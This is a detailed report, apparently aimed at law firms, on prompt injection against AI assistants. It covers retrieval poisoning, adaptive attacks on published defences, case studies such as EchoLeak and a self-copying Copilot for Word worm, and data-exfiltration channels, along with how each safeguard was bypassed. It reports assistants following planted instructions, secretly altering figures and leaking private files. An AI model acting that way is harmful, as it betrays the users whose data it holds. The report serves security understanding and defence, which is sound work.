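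Attacks succeeded less often, but some still worked. On a benchmark of injections hidden in ordinary text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the tests from StruQ, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% for familiar kinds of attack and from 45% to 36% for unfamiliar ones. The rotation marks where each token came from in a way that an attacker cannot forge, but the model still has to learn how to use that information.

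The experiments covered single exchanges, in which one instruction came with one piece of data. A legal assistant works over many turns, drawing on the lawyer's messages, its own earlier answers and the output of several tools. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, adapted ASIDE to the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B for comparison. In the paper's preferred configuration, attacks succeeded 8.70% of the time, and the model became worse at making tool calls. Worse tool calls would be a serious drawback for an assistant sold mainly on its connectors.

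*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that any classifier that learns to separate commands from data by content alone will, with a probability above zero, let through some text that an attacker controls. This is because the classifier must judge the text by its features, and the attacker chooses the text. A second model that screens the same text has the same limitation.

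*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and have no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts. Shared embeddings prevent the model from reliably identifying where a token came from. Attention, which lets each token draw information from others, allows untrusted text into the calculations that control the model's behaviour. Finite training can't guarantee the same response to every phrasing of a request, because the possible phrasings are endless.

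Both results show that the error rate can't be zero under their assumptions, but neither establishes how large it is. A failure rate of one in a billion would be consistent with the theorems and would matter little to a law firm. ASIDE also falls outside some of the assumptions, because it embeds instructions and data differently and the role of each token comes from outside the text. But the contract still passes through the same attention mechanism as the request, and ASIDE's remaining failures suggest that this shared processing matters in practice.

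### What happens when attackers adapt

An attacker must find a rare error to exploit it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how hard that is for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated attack.

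The researchers instead tailored their attacks to each defence. They proposed candidate texts, tested and scored them, and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested changes and a genetic algorithm chose among them. Another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its successes and failures. The researchers also tried gradient-based attacks, which calculate the changes to the text that would help most, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

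Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack produced the attacker's phrase in every case the team tested, often by imitating a system prompt. Two other defences change only the prompt, by marking off parts of the input or by repeating the user's request after the document. Attack success rates against them rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Separate screening models also failed. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time.

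In one successful technique that is particularly relevant to contracts, the attacker presents the malicious action as a step the assistant must take before it can complete the lawyer's task. The injected instruction doesn't compete with the lawyer's request, so reminding the assistant of that request doesn't help much.

Attackers in the study could use large amounts of computing power, and many of the automated attacks received detailed scores after each attempt. A supplier negotiating an NDA gets no such scores from the buyer's assistant. The researchers chose these generous conditions because they wanted to test whether the defences were reliable, not to measure the resources an attack would require. They also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the tests differed. ASIDE was not among the 12 defences tested.

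The finding therefore casts doubt on low attack success rates from fixed tests, including those vendors publish, but it doesn't show that every real attacker will succeed 90% of the time.

### How much better newer models resist

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, and current models do much better. The table gives results from 2026, with the conditions their sources report. The first three rows cover tests by Gray Swan.

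| Model | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 scenarios, one attempt | About 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same 19 scenarios, one attempt and then 100 | 0.1%, and still near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One attempt, and then 100 adaptive attempts | About 0.1%, and 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
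| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. This comparison is the clearest sign of progress because both models faced the same test. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. The coding figures are from the same release and come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

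GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks in October but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. The lower figure is the relevant one for lawyers because attacks through contracts are indirect.

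A defender of current models could reasonably argue that the theoretical problem no longer matters much in practice. If a hostile contract has a one-in-a-thousand chance of manipulating the model, few counterparties would risk their reputation and the deal to try it, and a junior lawyer probably makes serious mistakes more often than that.

The main reply is that a model may score well on a benchmark because it is familiar with known attacks. Ye and colleagues tested this with a new attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, the working notes it writes before an answer. In 100 attempts to steal a file, standard injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against most of the models. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model tested. A separate experiment on harmful chat requests suggested that the fake reasoning works because it sounds like the model. Rephrasing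 it to remove that resemblance, while keeping the same argument, cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

Those were models from 2025, and developers have had time to train against this attack. It is unclear whether the newest models have learned to track the source of text or have just learned many more patterns. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model's boundary between data and instructions has errors.

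The improvement on Gray Swan's scenarios is large enough that a firm with a choice of models should prefer a resistant one. But the rates depend heavily on the task and the attacker's effort, and none of the figures above comes from a test specifically of contract review.

### What "reliably" means under repeated attempts

A small chance of failure grows when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

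1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

*k* is the number of hostile attempts, not the number of documents. If a firm reviews 10,000 contracts a year and ten of them contain a payload, *k* is 10. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the firm's chance of at least one successful attack that year is about 1%.

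Real attempts are seldom independent, because sending the same payload to the same model again tends to produce the same result. Suppose 1% of payloads always work and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one payload at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, far below the 63% in the table.

Published results show the same effect. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card of February 5, 2026, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in one test without added safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, so attacks apparently succeeded early in some scenarios and almost never in others. For Opus 4.7, a single-attempt rate of 0.1% predicts a 9.5% success rate after 100 independent attempts,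 but Anthropic reported 5–6%. This difference may be due to rounding, because a true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and predict almost exactly the reported result.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study did. A supplier that practises on its own copy of the assistant can put only its best version in the NDA. The buyer would then face a single attempt with a success rate much higher than the published average. The formula doesn't describe this case, because the failed attempts happened where the buyer couldn't see them.

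A payload that works against one firm may also work against others using the same product, until the vendor notices and changes it. But a failed attempt may alert the lawyer and end the negotiation, so an attacker who can't practise privately may get only one try.

No current model separates data from instructions as reliably as a parameterised query, which fails no more often after a million attempts than after one. Many firms could accept a lower standard for a tool that only summarizes than for one that can also open other clients' files and send email.

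David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who doesn't have them. The assistant in the NDA example fits this description because the buyer let it open the pricing memo, which the supplier could not access. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. But for a language model, David C recommends designs that assume it will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do, and advises against using one at all where the remaining risk is too high.

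## How document retrieval brings hostile text and private files together

In the NDA example, the lawyer opened the supplier's file and knew who had written it. Many assistants also look for material themselves, using a search program that selects passages by subject. Unless its developers add other rules, the program doesn't check who wrote a passage or how confidential it is. A search on one subject can therefore give the model a stranger's text together with a client's secrets.

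### How retrieval works

Before a lawyer asks anything, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) software cuts every document in the store into chunks, because the models that index text accept only a limited amount at a time. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, mention one such model with a limit of 512 tokens, roughly a page of a contract. A chunk may contain one long clause, several short ones, or the end of one clause and the start of the next.

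An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chunks on similar subjects get similar embeddings even if their wording differs, so a search for "cap on liability" can find a clause headed "limitation of damages".

When the lawyer asks a question, the software embeds the question too and measures how close it is to each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

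cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ × ‖*d*‖)

Here *q* is the question's embedding and *d* is the chunk's. To calculate *q* · *d*, the software multiplies each number in *q* by the matching number in *d* and adds the results. ‖*q*‖ is the length of *q*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

The software takes the *k* chunks with the highest scores (five, in the experiments by Chang and colleagues) and inserts them into the context window with the lawyer's question. The model then bases its answer on those chunks.

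Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose there are only three, which represent how much a text concerns liability, insurance and email. A lawyer asks what cap on liability the firm usually accepts, and the question's embedding is (3, 1, 0).

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction under a heading about liability caps | (3, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
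| The firm's standard clause on liability and insurance | (2, 2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Memo on an earlier negotiation | (1, 2, 1) | 0.65 |
| The same planted instruction without the heading | (1, 0, 3) | 0.30 |

The score in the top row is (3×3 + 1×1 + 0×1) ÷ (√10 × √11), or 10 ÷ 10.49. The planted chunk scores higher than the firm's real clause because half of the real clause is about insurance. If the software takes two chunks, the model reads both the planted one and the firm's clause. Without its heading, the planted instruction is mostly about sending email, so it never reaches the model.

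### The two conditions for a successful attack

For an attack through retrieval to work, the search must pick the planted chunk and the model must act on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They wrote each hostile text in two parts, one to match the question and one to produce the attacker's answer. If the attacker can't inspect the search software, the matching part can repeat the question, as *TRIS* (2026), a proposed defence, explains.

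Zou and colleagues planted false facts rather than instructions. For example, one text leads a chatbot to name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. In one test, they added five texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Five texts can fill every place in a search that returns five chunks.

Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used one, written as an update to established knowledge. The text gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and cites authorities for the new answer. The attack succeeded for 61–91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model.

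That study used small models and small document stores of 115 to 9,139 legitimate passages. A small store makes the retrieval condition easier to meet because the planted text competes with fewer passages. Stores this small would be unrealistic for a web search, but a matter folder may well contain only a few hundred documents.

A search is less likely to retrieve a hostile instruction than a false answer, because the false answer is already about the subject of the question. Chang and colleagues added hostile instructions to 11 standard search collections, and ordinary questions never retrieved them. They then used a program to find a short prefix, sometimes only ten tokens long, that made the hostile text more similar to a chosen question. The program tries many prefixes, keeps those that increase the similarity most and bases the next batch on them. It needs only ordinary paid access to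 the embedding model and can cost as little as $0.21 per question. With these prefixes, the search retrieved the hostile text almost every time.

In one of the complete attacks, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject. A single planted email caused an assistant based on GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, a kind of login credential, in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might act on such an email much less often. But whether the email is retrieved doesn't depend on which language model reads it afterwards.

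A counterparty may not need an optimized prefix, because its draft is a real contract whose clauses on liability, termination and price naturally match a lawyer's questions. The payload only has to land in the same chunk as a relevant clause. This depends partly on luck, since the attacker can't see where the software will split the document.

### When the user no longer chooses the document

A hostile file in a retrieval system can take effect long after it arrives. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a payload in the document store can persist across queries and sessions.

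Suppose a supplier's NDA contains a prompt injection, and a lawyer files it in March without showing it to any AI. In November, a colleague who acts for a different client asks the assistant how the firm usually limits liability. If the search covers both matters, the results may include both the NDA, with its injected instructions, and confidential advice to the second client. The colleague never opened the NDA and may not know it exists.

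The delay has disadvantages for the attacker. An email to the supplier's lawyer looked normal during the supplier's own negotiation, but the same address would look out of place in an unrelated matter. The supplier also can't choose whose papers it gets. An attacker who wants one particular memo would therefore do better to attack during the original matter. Later searches are more useful to an attacker who would take anything valuable, since each one is another chance to get something.

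A firm's exposure depends on how documents get into the collections its assistant searches. Outsiders can't easily plant text in a precedent bank (a library of model contracts and clauses) if the firm's own lawyers write every entry. But if software adds each signed agreement automatically, the bank accumulates clauses that counterparties drafted. Lawyers also tend to ask a precedent bank predictable questions, which makes it easier for an attacker to write text that the assistant will retrieve.

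In a deal room, outsiders supply much of the content by design. A buyer's assistant might search the seller's papers together with the buyer's own valuation notes, which the seller would like to see. A seller could face a similar risk if its assistant reads one bidder's questions and can also open rival offers.

Firms also share folders with clients, expert witnesses and other law firms, and an outsider with editing rights can change a file after somebody has checked it. These risks follow from how retrieval works, but no public incident appears to involve a precedent bank, a deal room or a law firm's shared folder.

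### EchoLeak

Researchers have shown the whole sequence, from retrieval to data theft, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot answered employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders who couldn't use Copilot could still email an employee.

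The attacker's email looked like a guide for staff. It addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. It repeated the same instructions under headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence. When software splits such an email into chunks, each chunk matches a different subject, so the email has many chances of being retrieved. The researchers called this technique RAG spraying.

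They had also considered a subtler method, swapping a few characters, such as "5" for "s", which leaves a text readable to a language model but can change its embedding a great deal. They dropped the idea because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. The headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various subjects.

The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question on one of these subjects. Copilot's search then placed part of the email in the context window beside the employee's own material. Copilot followed the email's instructions to put the most sensitive information in the context window into a web address, and its answer included an image with that address. To display the image, the employee's browser automatically sent a request containing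 the private data to that address.

Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside content on request. The attacker pointed the image address at this service, which relayed the request and the data to the attacker's server.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email read like a message to a person |
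| Link redaction | Remove outside links and images from answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing them |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Teams service relayed the request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email asked its reader not to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

Link redaction and the content security policy both stopped simpler versions of the attack, but the researchers eventually found a way around each.

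The attack could take only what was in Copilot's context at the time: the conversation, the search results, and details such as the user's name. If a lawyer had asked about a deal, the attack might have exposed the firm's advice on it, whereas a question about parental leave would probably have exposed little of value.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives a timeline compiled from public sources. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, completed them on its own servers in May and published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't have to install anything. According to Ravia, no setting available to them would have prevented the attack.

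EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to steal data, although Chang and colleagues cite it as a real-world incident.

### Scope violation and the confused deputy

Ravia calls what happened in EchoLeak a scope violation, in which untrusted text causes a model to draw on private data that the text's author could not access. Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to guide a defence. Similarly, programmers could build specific protections against stack overflows, one kind of memory error, once they had a separate name for them. A defence against scope violations could ignore an email's wording and check whether an outsider's text is controlling what happens to internal data.

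This test is harder to apply in contract review. When a lawyer asks the assistant to compare the supplier's NDA with the firm's standard terms, the NDA is supposed to influence which private documents the assistant consults. Ravia's definition allows for this because it covers only cases where the user has not explicitly consented. But a lawyer who consents to the comparison has not consented to sending the standard terms to the supplier, and the software needs some way to distinguish the comparison from the disclosure.

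EchoLeak is also an example of a confused deputy, because Copilot used the employee's permissions on behalf of an outsider. Ravia compares Copilot to a "suid" program on a Unix computer, which runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it. Microsoft (2025) likewise warns that an attacker might use indirect prompt injection to steal the user's data or cause actions under the user's credentials.

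### Whether an injection has to address an AI

EchoLeak's email was a prompt injection even though it appeared to address a person. The researchers designed it to make Copilot act against its user, and they succeeded.

It is less clear whether planted facts count as prompt injection. Lu and colleagues describe their false updates as related to it but distinct. Their model still does what the user asked, but it relies on a false source, as a person might. One way to distinguish the two is by whether the text changes the model's task or only its information. A supplier's contract that falsely describes a liability cap as the market standard misinforms the assistant, whereas one that describes emailing the pricing memo as part of the review adds a task.

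Some texts belong to both categories. For example, a false statement that the client has approved a disclosure is only a claim of fact, but it may lead a model to disclose the information.

An attack also requires intent. Phi-3-medium's attempt to answer a harmless email was a malfunction, but the same malfunction could have caused a real leak if the email had asked for a confidential file.

### Instructions that copy themselves

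In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published an attack that spreads from one document to the next, whereas the EchoLeak email stayed in the mailbox that received it. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes how Copilot for Word copied hidden instructions into new documents, which then had the same effect as the original.

The instructions were in white 8-point type. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, they told Copilot to halve every financial figure in the report it was drafting. They also told it to copy the instructions into the new report and hide them there, supposedly to track sources and keep the report readable. Copilot did both without telling the user.

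In one test, the user asked only for a quarterly financial report, and Copilot found the infected file in the user's OneDrive without the user having to attach it. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the instructions took effect again when Copilot later used the new report as a source, even though the original file was gone.

Programs that copy themselves are called worms. Måløy says an earlier research project, Morris II, created an AI worm that spread through email assistants, and describes the Word attack as among the first to spread through normal document work in a mainstream office product. Willison (2026) had seen plenty of hidden white text before, but none designed to copy itself.

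Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on March 31. A redesigned editing feature, released on April 3, blocked the original wording, but by April 9 Måløy had found new wording that worked. On July 14 Microsoft upgraded the model behind Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5, and the next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. Måløy published the report on July 28, 144 days after notifying Microsoft instead of the planned 90. The report leaves out the exact text of the instructions because the attack still worked.

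Microsoft told the press that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". This is consistent with Måløy's account if Microsoft meant the specific versions it had received and Måløy meant the whole class of attack.

The worm spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is in its context, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Måløy demonstrated two such steps of infection, which changed figures but did not send any data out. *Hidden instructions in the document* (2026), a training page edited by Luke Topfer, noted in August that nobody had independently reproduced the attack or reported it in real use. While the text remains private, outsiders also can't check whether reworded versions still work. All the published tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

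Instructions can also persist outside documents. According to iTnews, Måløy had earlier found that a web page could cause Copilot to save an unwanted memory, which lasted across sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, also patched, and includes one demonstration that combines persistence with data theft.

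### What copying would mean for contract templates

Nobody appears to have tested the Word attack on contract templates, so its effect on them has to be inferred. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, notes that the attack's instructions run again when someone uses an infected document as a template. Lawyers may reuse a contract template hundreds of times. If the instructions got into one, every contract drafted from it could carry them to the client, the other side and the other side's assistant. The attack could alter figures such as liability caps, notice periods or prices.

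Once the payload was in the template, it could spread without Copilot, because a lawyer who saves the template under a new name copies everything in it, including white text. Copilot would be needed only to move the payload from a counterparty's document into the template, which the counterparty can't access.

Lawyers routinely use software to compare drafts. It marks every inserted word, usually regardless of colour, so it should reveal a passage that Copilot had added to a clean document. But if the template already contained the passage, comparing the new contract with the template would show no change. The firm would have to compare the template with an older copy that it knew to be clean.

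### Why access rights don't solve the problem

Law firms control which lawyers can open which files, and assistants are generally supposed to respect these permissions. In Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak, Copilot can read only what the employee can read. That access was enough for the attack, because the attacker wanted the employee's files.

An access check determines whether a user is allowed to open a file. In the NDA example, the lawyer is allowed to open both the supplier's NDA and the pricing memo, so the assistant passes both checks. The checks do not depend on whose text caused the assistant to open the memo.

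More detailed permissions don't change this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists a design called AC-RAG that enforces authorization rules for individual pieces of retrieved knowledge. Such rules could keep a trainee's search from returning a passage reserved for partners, but they wouldn't block the supplier's NDA, because the lawyer is entitled to read it and has to read it to do the job.

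Access rights limit the damage, so the potential harm depends on who is using the assistant. A hostile chunk in the session of a trainee with access to three matters can expose only those three, while the same chunk in a senior partner's session might reach most of the firm's files. Firms also use ethical walls to keep lawyers on one matter away from the files of a client with conflicting interests. If the assistant enforces the wall, an injection in those lawyers' sessions can't reach the files behind it.

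A firm could also restrict each search to the current matter, even when the lawyer has access to others. The March NDA would then not appear in another client's work in November. But lawyers would lose much of the benefit of retrieval, since a precedent bank is useful for its earlier matters. The restriction also wouldn't protect the pricing memo, which was in the same matter folder as the supplier's NDA.

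Reddy and Gujral recommend that assistants answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it, but lawyers reviewing contracts almost always do.

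## The channels through which data leaves

An exfiltration channel is any route by which data the assistant has read can reach an attacker. A supplier whose hostile clause is in the context window alongside a client's pricing memo needs such a channel to get the memo's contents. Email is the obvious one, but images, links and forms can also cause a computer to contact the attacker's server.

| Channel | How much it can carry | What the user must do | What the user sees |
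|---|---|---|---|
| Image or other content that the browser fetches | About two pages of text per request | Nothing beyond asking a question | A tiny or broken image, or nothing |
| Link | About two pages of text per click | Click it | An ordinary link |
| Message or file sent by a tool | Whole files | Nothing, unless the software requires approval | Often nothing except a log entry |
| Request to a trusted domain | From one letter to a whole file | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
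| False login page | A password, and then whatever the account can open | Type the password | A familiar login screen |

These kinds overlap. The Claude Cowork upload, for example, sent a file to a trusted domain.

### Images that carry data in their addresses

EchoLeak leaked data through the address of an image. The same route exists in many other assistants because they format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that represents an image by its web address. The address can contain extra text, just as the address of a search results page contains the search terms, and the browser sends that text to the server when it fetches the image.

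Many web servers reject addresses longer than about 8,000 characters. A space takes three characters in an address, so one request can carry roughly 6,000 characters of English, or two pages of a contract. An answer can include several images, each with its own request.

An early example was an attack on Writer.com, a writing assistant for companies. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes a test in which a user uploaded a file of invented client data (names, social security numbers, revenue figures and salaries) and asked for a report that also drew on a web page. The page contained an instruction in white text. Writer.com followed it and added an image to the report, and the browser's request for that image carried the contents of the file.

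Writer.com's content security policy allowed every address on CloudFront, an Amazon service that anyone can pay to use, so the researchers collected the data there.

PromptArmor reported the weakness to Writer.com on November 29, 2023. The company answered on December 5 that it did not consider this a security issue, because real customer accounts had no access to websites. PromptArmor replied that paid accounts had the same weakness, and published its findings on December 15. Willison (2023), in *Data exfiltration from Writer.com with indirect prompt injection*, took the company's answer as a sign of how hard people find it to understand prompt injection, even when someone explains it clearly. By December 19, Writer.com had stopped displaying Markdown images and clickable links.

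That fix would make a legal research tool less useful, because its users need links to the cases it cites. A less drastic option is to ask the user before loading anything from an outside site, but this works only if the browser waits for the answer before requesting anything. *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of another PromptArmor report, describes a malicious résumé that caused Notion's assistant to add an image to a company's hiring tracker. Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside address, but the browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked even if the user answered no.

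### Links and previews

The Writer.com researchers also showed versions of the attack that used links. In one, the model ended its answer with a "learn more" link whose address contained the user's uploaded files. In another, the address contained the first three messages of the conversation. No data leaves until the user clicks, and a careful user could notice the long address first. This is weak protection for lawyers, who are supposed to click on an assistant's sources to check them.

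Link previews can leak data without anyone clicking a link. When someone posts a link in a messaging app such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, the app's server fetches the page to make a small preview. If an assistant posts a link to an attacker's site with private data in the URL, that fetch sends the data to the attacker. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports tests in which this happened in Teams with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and in Slack with certain bots. A leak that required a click on a web page may therefore become automatic when a firm moves its assistant into a team chat.

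### Trusted sites that pass data on

A list of approved sites protects data only if strangers can't use any of those sites to collect or forward it. The email program Superhuman allowed its browser page to load images from Google's documents domain, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's creator can make a link with the answers already filled in. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, requesting such a link, as a browser does when it loads an image, was enough to submit the form.

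An attacker sent an email telling Superhuman's assistant that the user needed a form for giving feedback on search results. When the user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail, the assistant added the text of those emails to the form's URL and used that URL as the source of an image in its answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the attacker's form. The user hadn't opened the attacker's email and didn't click on anything. A single answer could leak several complete emails, or parts of more than 40.

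PromptArmor reported the problem on the night of Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. It released more fixes in the following weeks as the researchers found similar weaknesses in related products. One of those products, Grammarly's document editor, was less exposed because its assistant appeared to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it seldom handled private data and a stranger's text together.

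These repairs didn't change Google Forms. PromptArmor describes the same trick in OpenAI's Codex, which sent legal correspondence and other emails to an attacker's form when asked to sort through an inbox.

Other lists of approved sites have failed for different reasons:

- Google's early chatbot Bard could load images only from Google's own domain. That domain also hosts Apps Script, a service on which anyone can run a small program that records incoming data, as Willison (2023), in *Hacking Google Bard*, explains.
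- Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there, according to Willison.
- The default list for Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public site whose purpose is to record the requests people send to it.

An approved site may also fetch pages on request. EchoLeak sent its image request through a Microsoft Teams service that does this. In 2026 the security company Varonis similarly used Bing in SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. Microsoft's policy let the browser contact Bing, and Bing's image search fetched a picture from whatever address it received. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the address contained the title of one of the victim's emails. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*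 reports that the victim had to click a genuine microsoft.com link once to start the attack.

The newest case is a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026) described in *ReLeak* on December 3, 2026. Like EchoLeak, they begin with an email the victim never opens. One again sends an image request through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The others use a link to a saved file and code that Copilot runs. Microsoft fixed the three between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers know of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had closed EchoLeak's image route more than a year earlier, so fixing one relay did not remove the general method.

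Trusted sites are a particular problem for law firms because the services they would naturally approve, such as Box, Docusign and virtual data rooms, exist to share documents with people outside the firm.

### Claude's web fetch tool

An assistant can also request web pages through its own software. The user's browser isn't involved, so a content security policy doesn't apply. Every request discloses the address it asks for, so even a tool that only reads pages can leak data. In September 2025, for example, the search tool in Notion's assistant accepted complete web addresses as search terms. Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Abi Raghuram used this to leak a client list, including revenue figures, through instructions hidden in a PDF.

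Anthropic had anticipated this problem. Claude's web fetch tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it. An instruction to add private data to the end of an attacker's address would therefore fail, even if the model followed it. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) tried this first, and the software blocked it.

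Ayush Paul then built a website whose first page had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link on every page led to another page of links for the next letter. Claude could spell out a name by following the links in order, and the rules allowed every address. The server's log showed which links Claude had chosen.

In the first trials, Paul asked Claude directly to spell the name. A real attack needed a pretext, and several that Paul tried made Claude suspicious. The pretext that worked was a coffee shop's website with a fake security check that supposedly required AI assistants to identify the person they were working for. The site showed the check only to Claude, so a person was less likely to notice it. Claude disclosed Paul's name, employer and home town from its memory of earlier conversations. People often use their home town as the answer to a security question.

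Anthropic's rule prevented Claude from writing an address, but Claude could still convey information by choosing which link to follow. If a page has *n* links, one choice can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each visit carried at most 4.75 bits, or one character.

At that speed, a 12,000-character pricing memo would take about 12,000 visits, which somebody would probably notice. But a slow channel is still dangerous when the secret is short. The supplier in the NDA example mainly wants to know the highest price the buyer would pay. If that is $4,250,000, a site with a link for each digit would need only seven visits.

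Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow links on pages it has fetched. The company paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem (Willison reported both points on July 15, 2026). The remaining rules let Claude choose among search results, but an attacker would have to control many of those results to learn much from the choice.

### Messages and files sent by tools

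A tool that sends email, uploads files or issues signature requests can transmit a complete document. PromptArmor demonstrated data theft by email in Agent Builder, OpenAI's software for building automated workflows. The researchers built a sales workflow that read enquiries from an online form and customer records from Salesforce, then wrote personalised emails. A hostile enquiry caused the workflow to email customers' data to the attacker.

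The usual control is to require a person's approval before the assistant sends anything out. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 how an exception that seems safe can defeat this control. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork needs permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that it needed no permission when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

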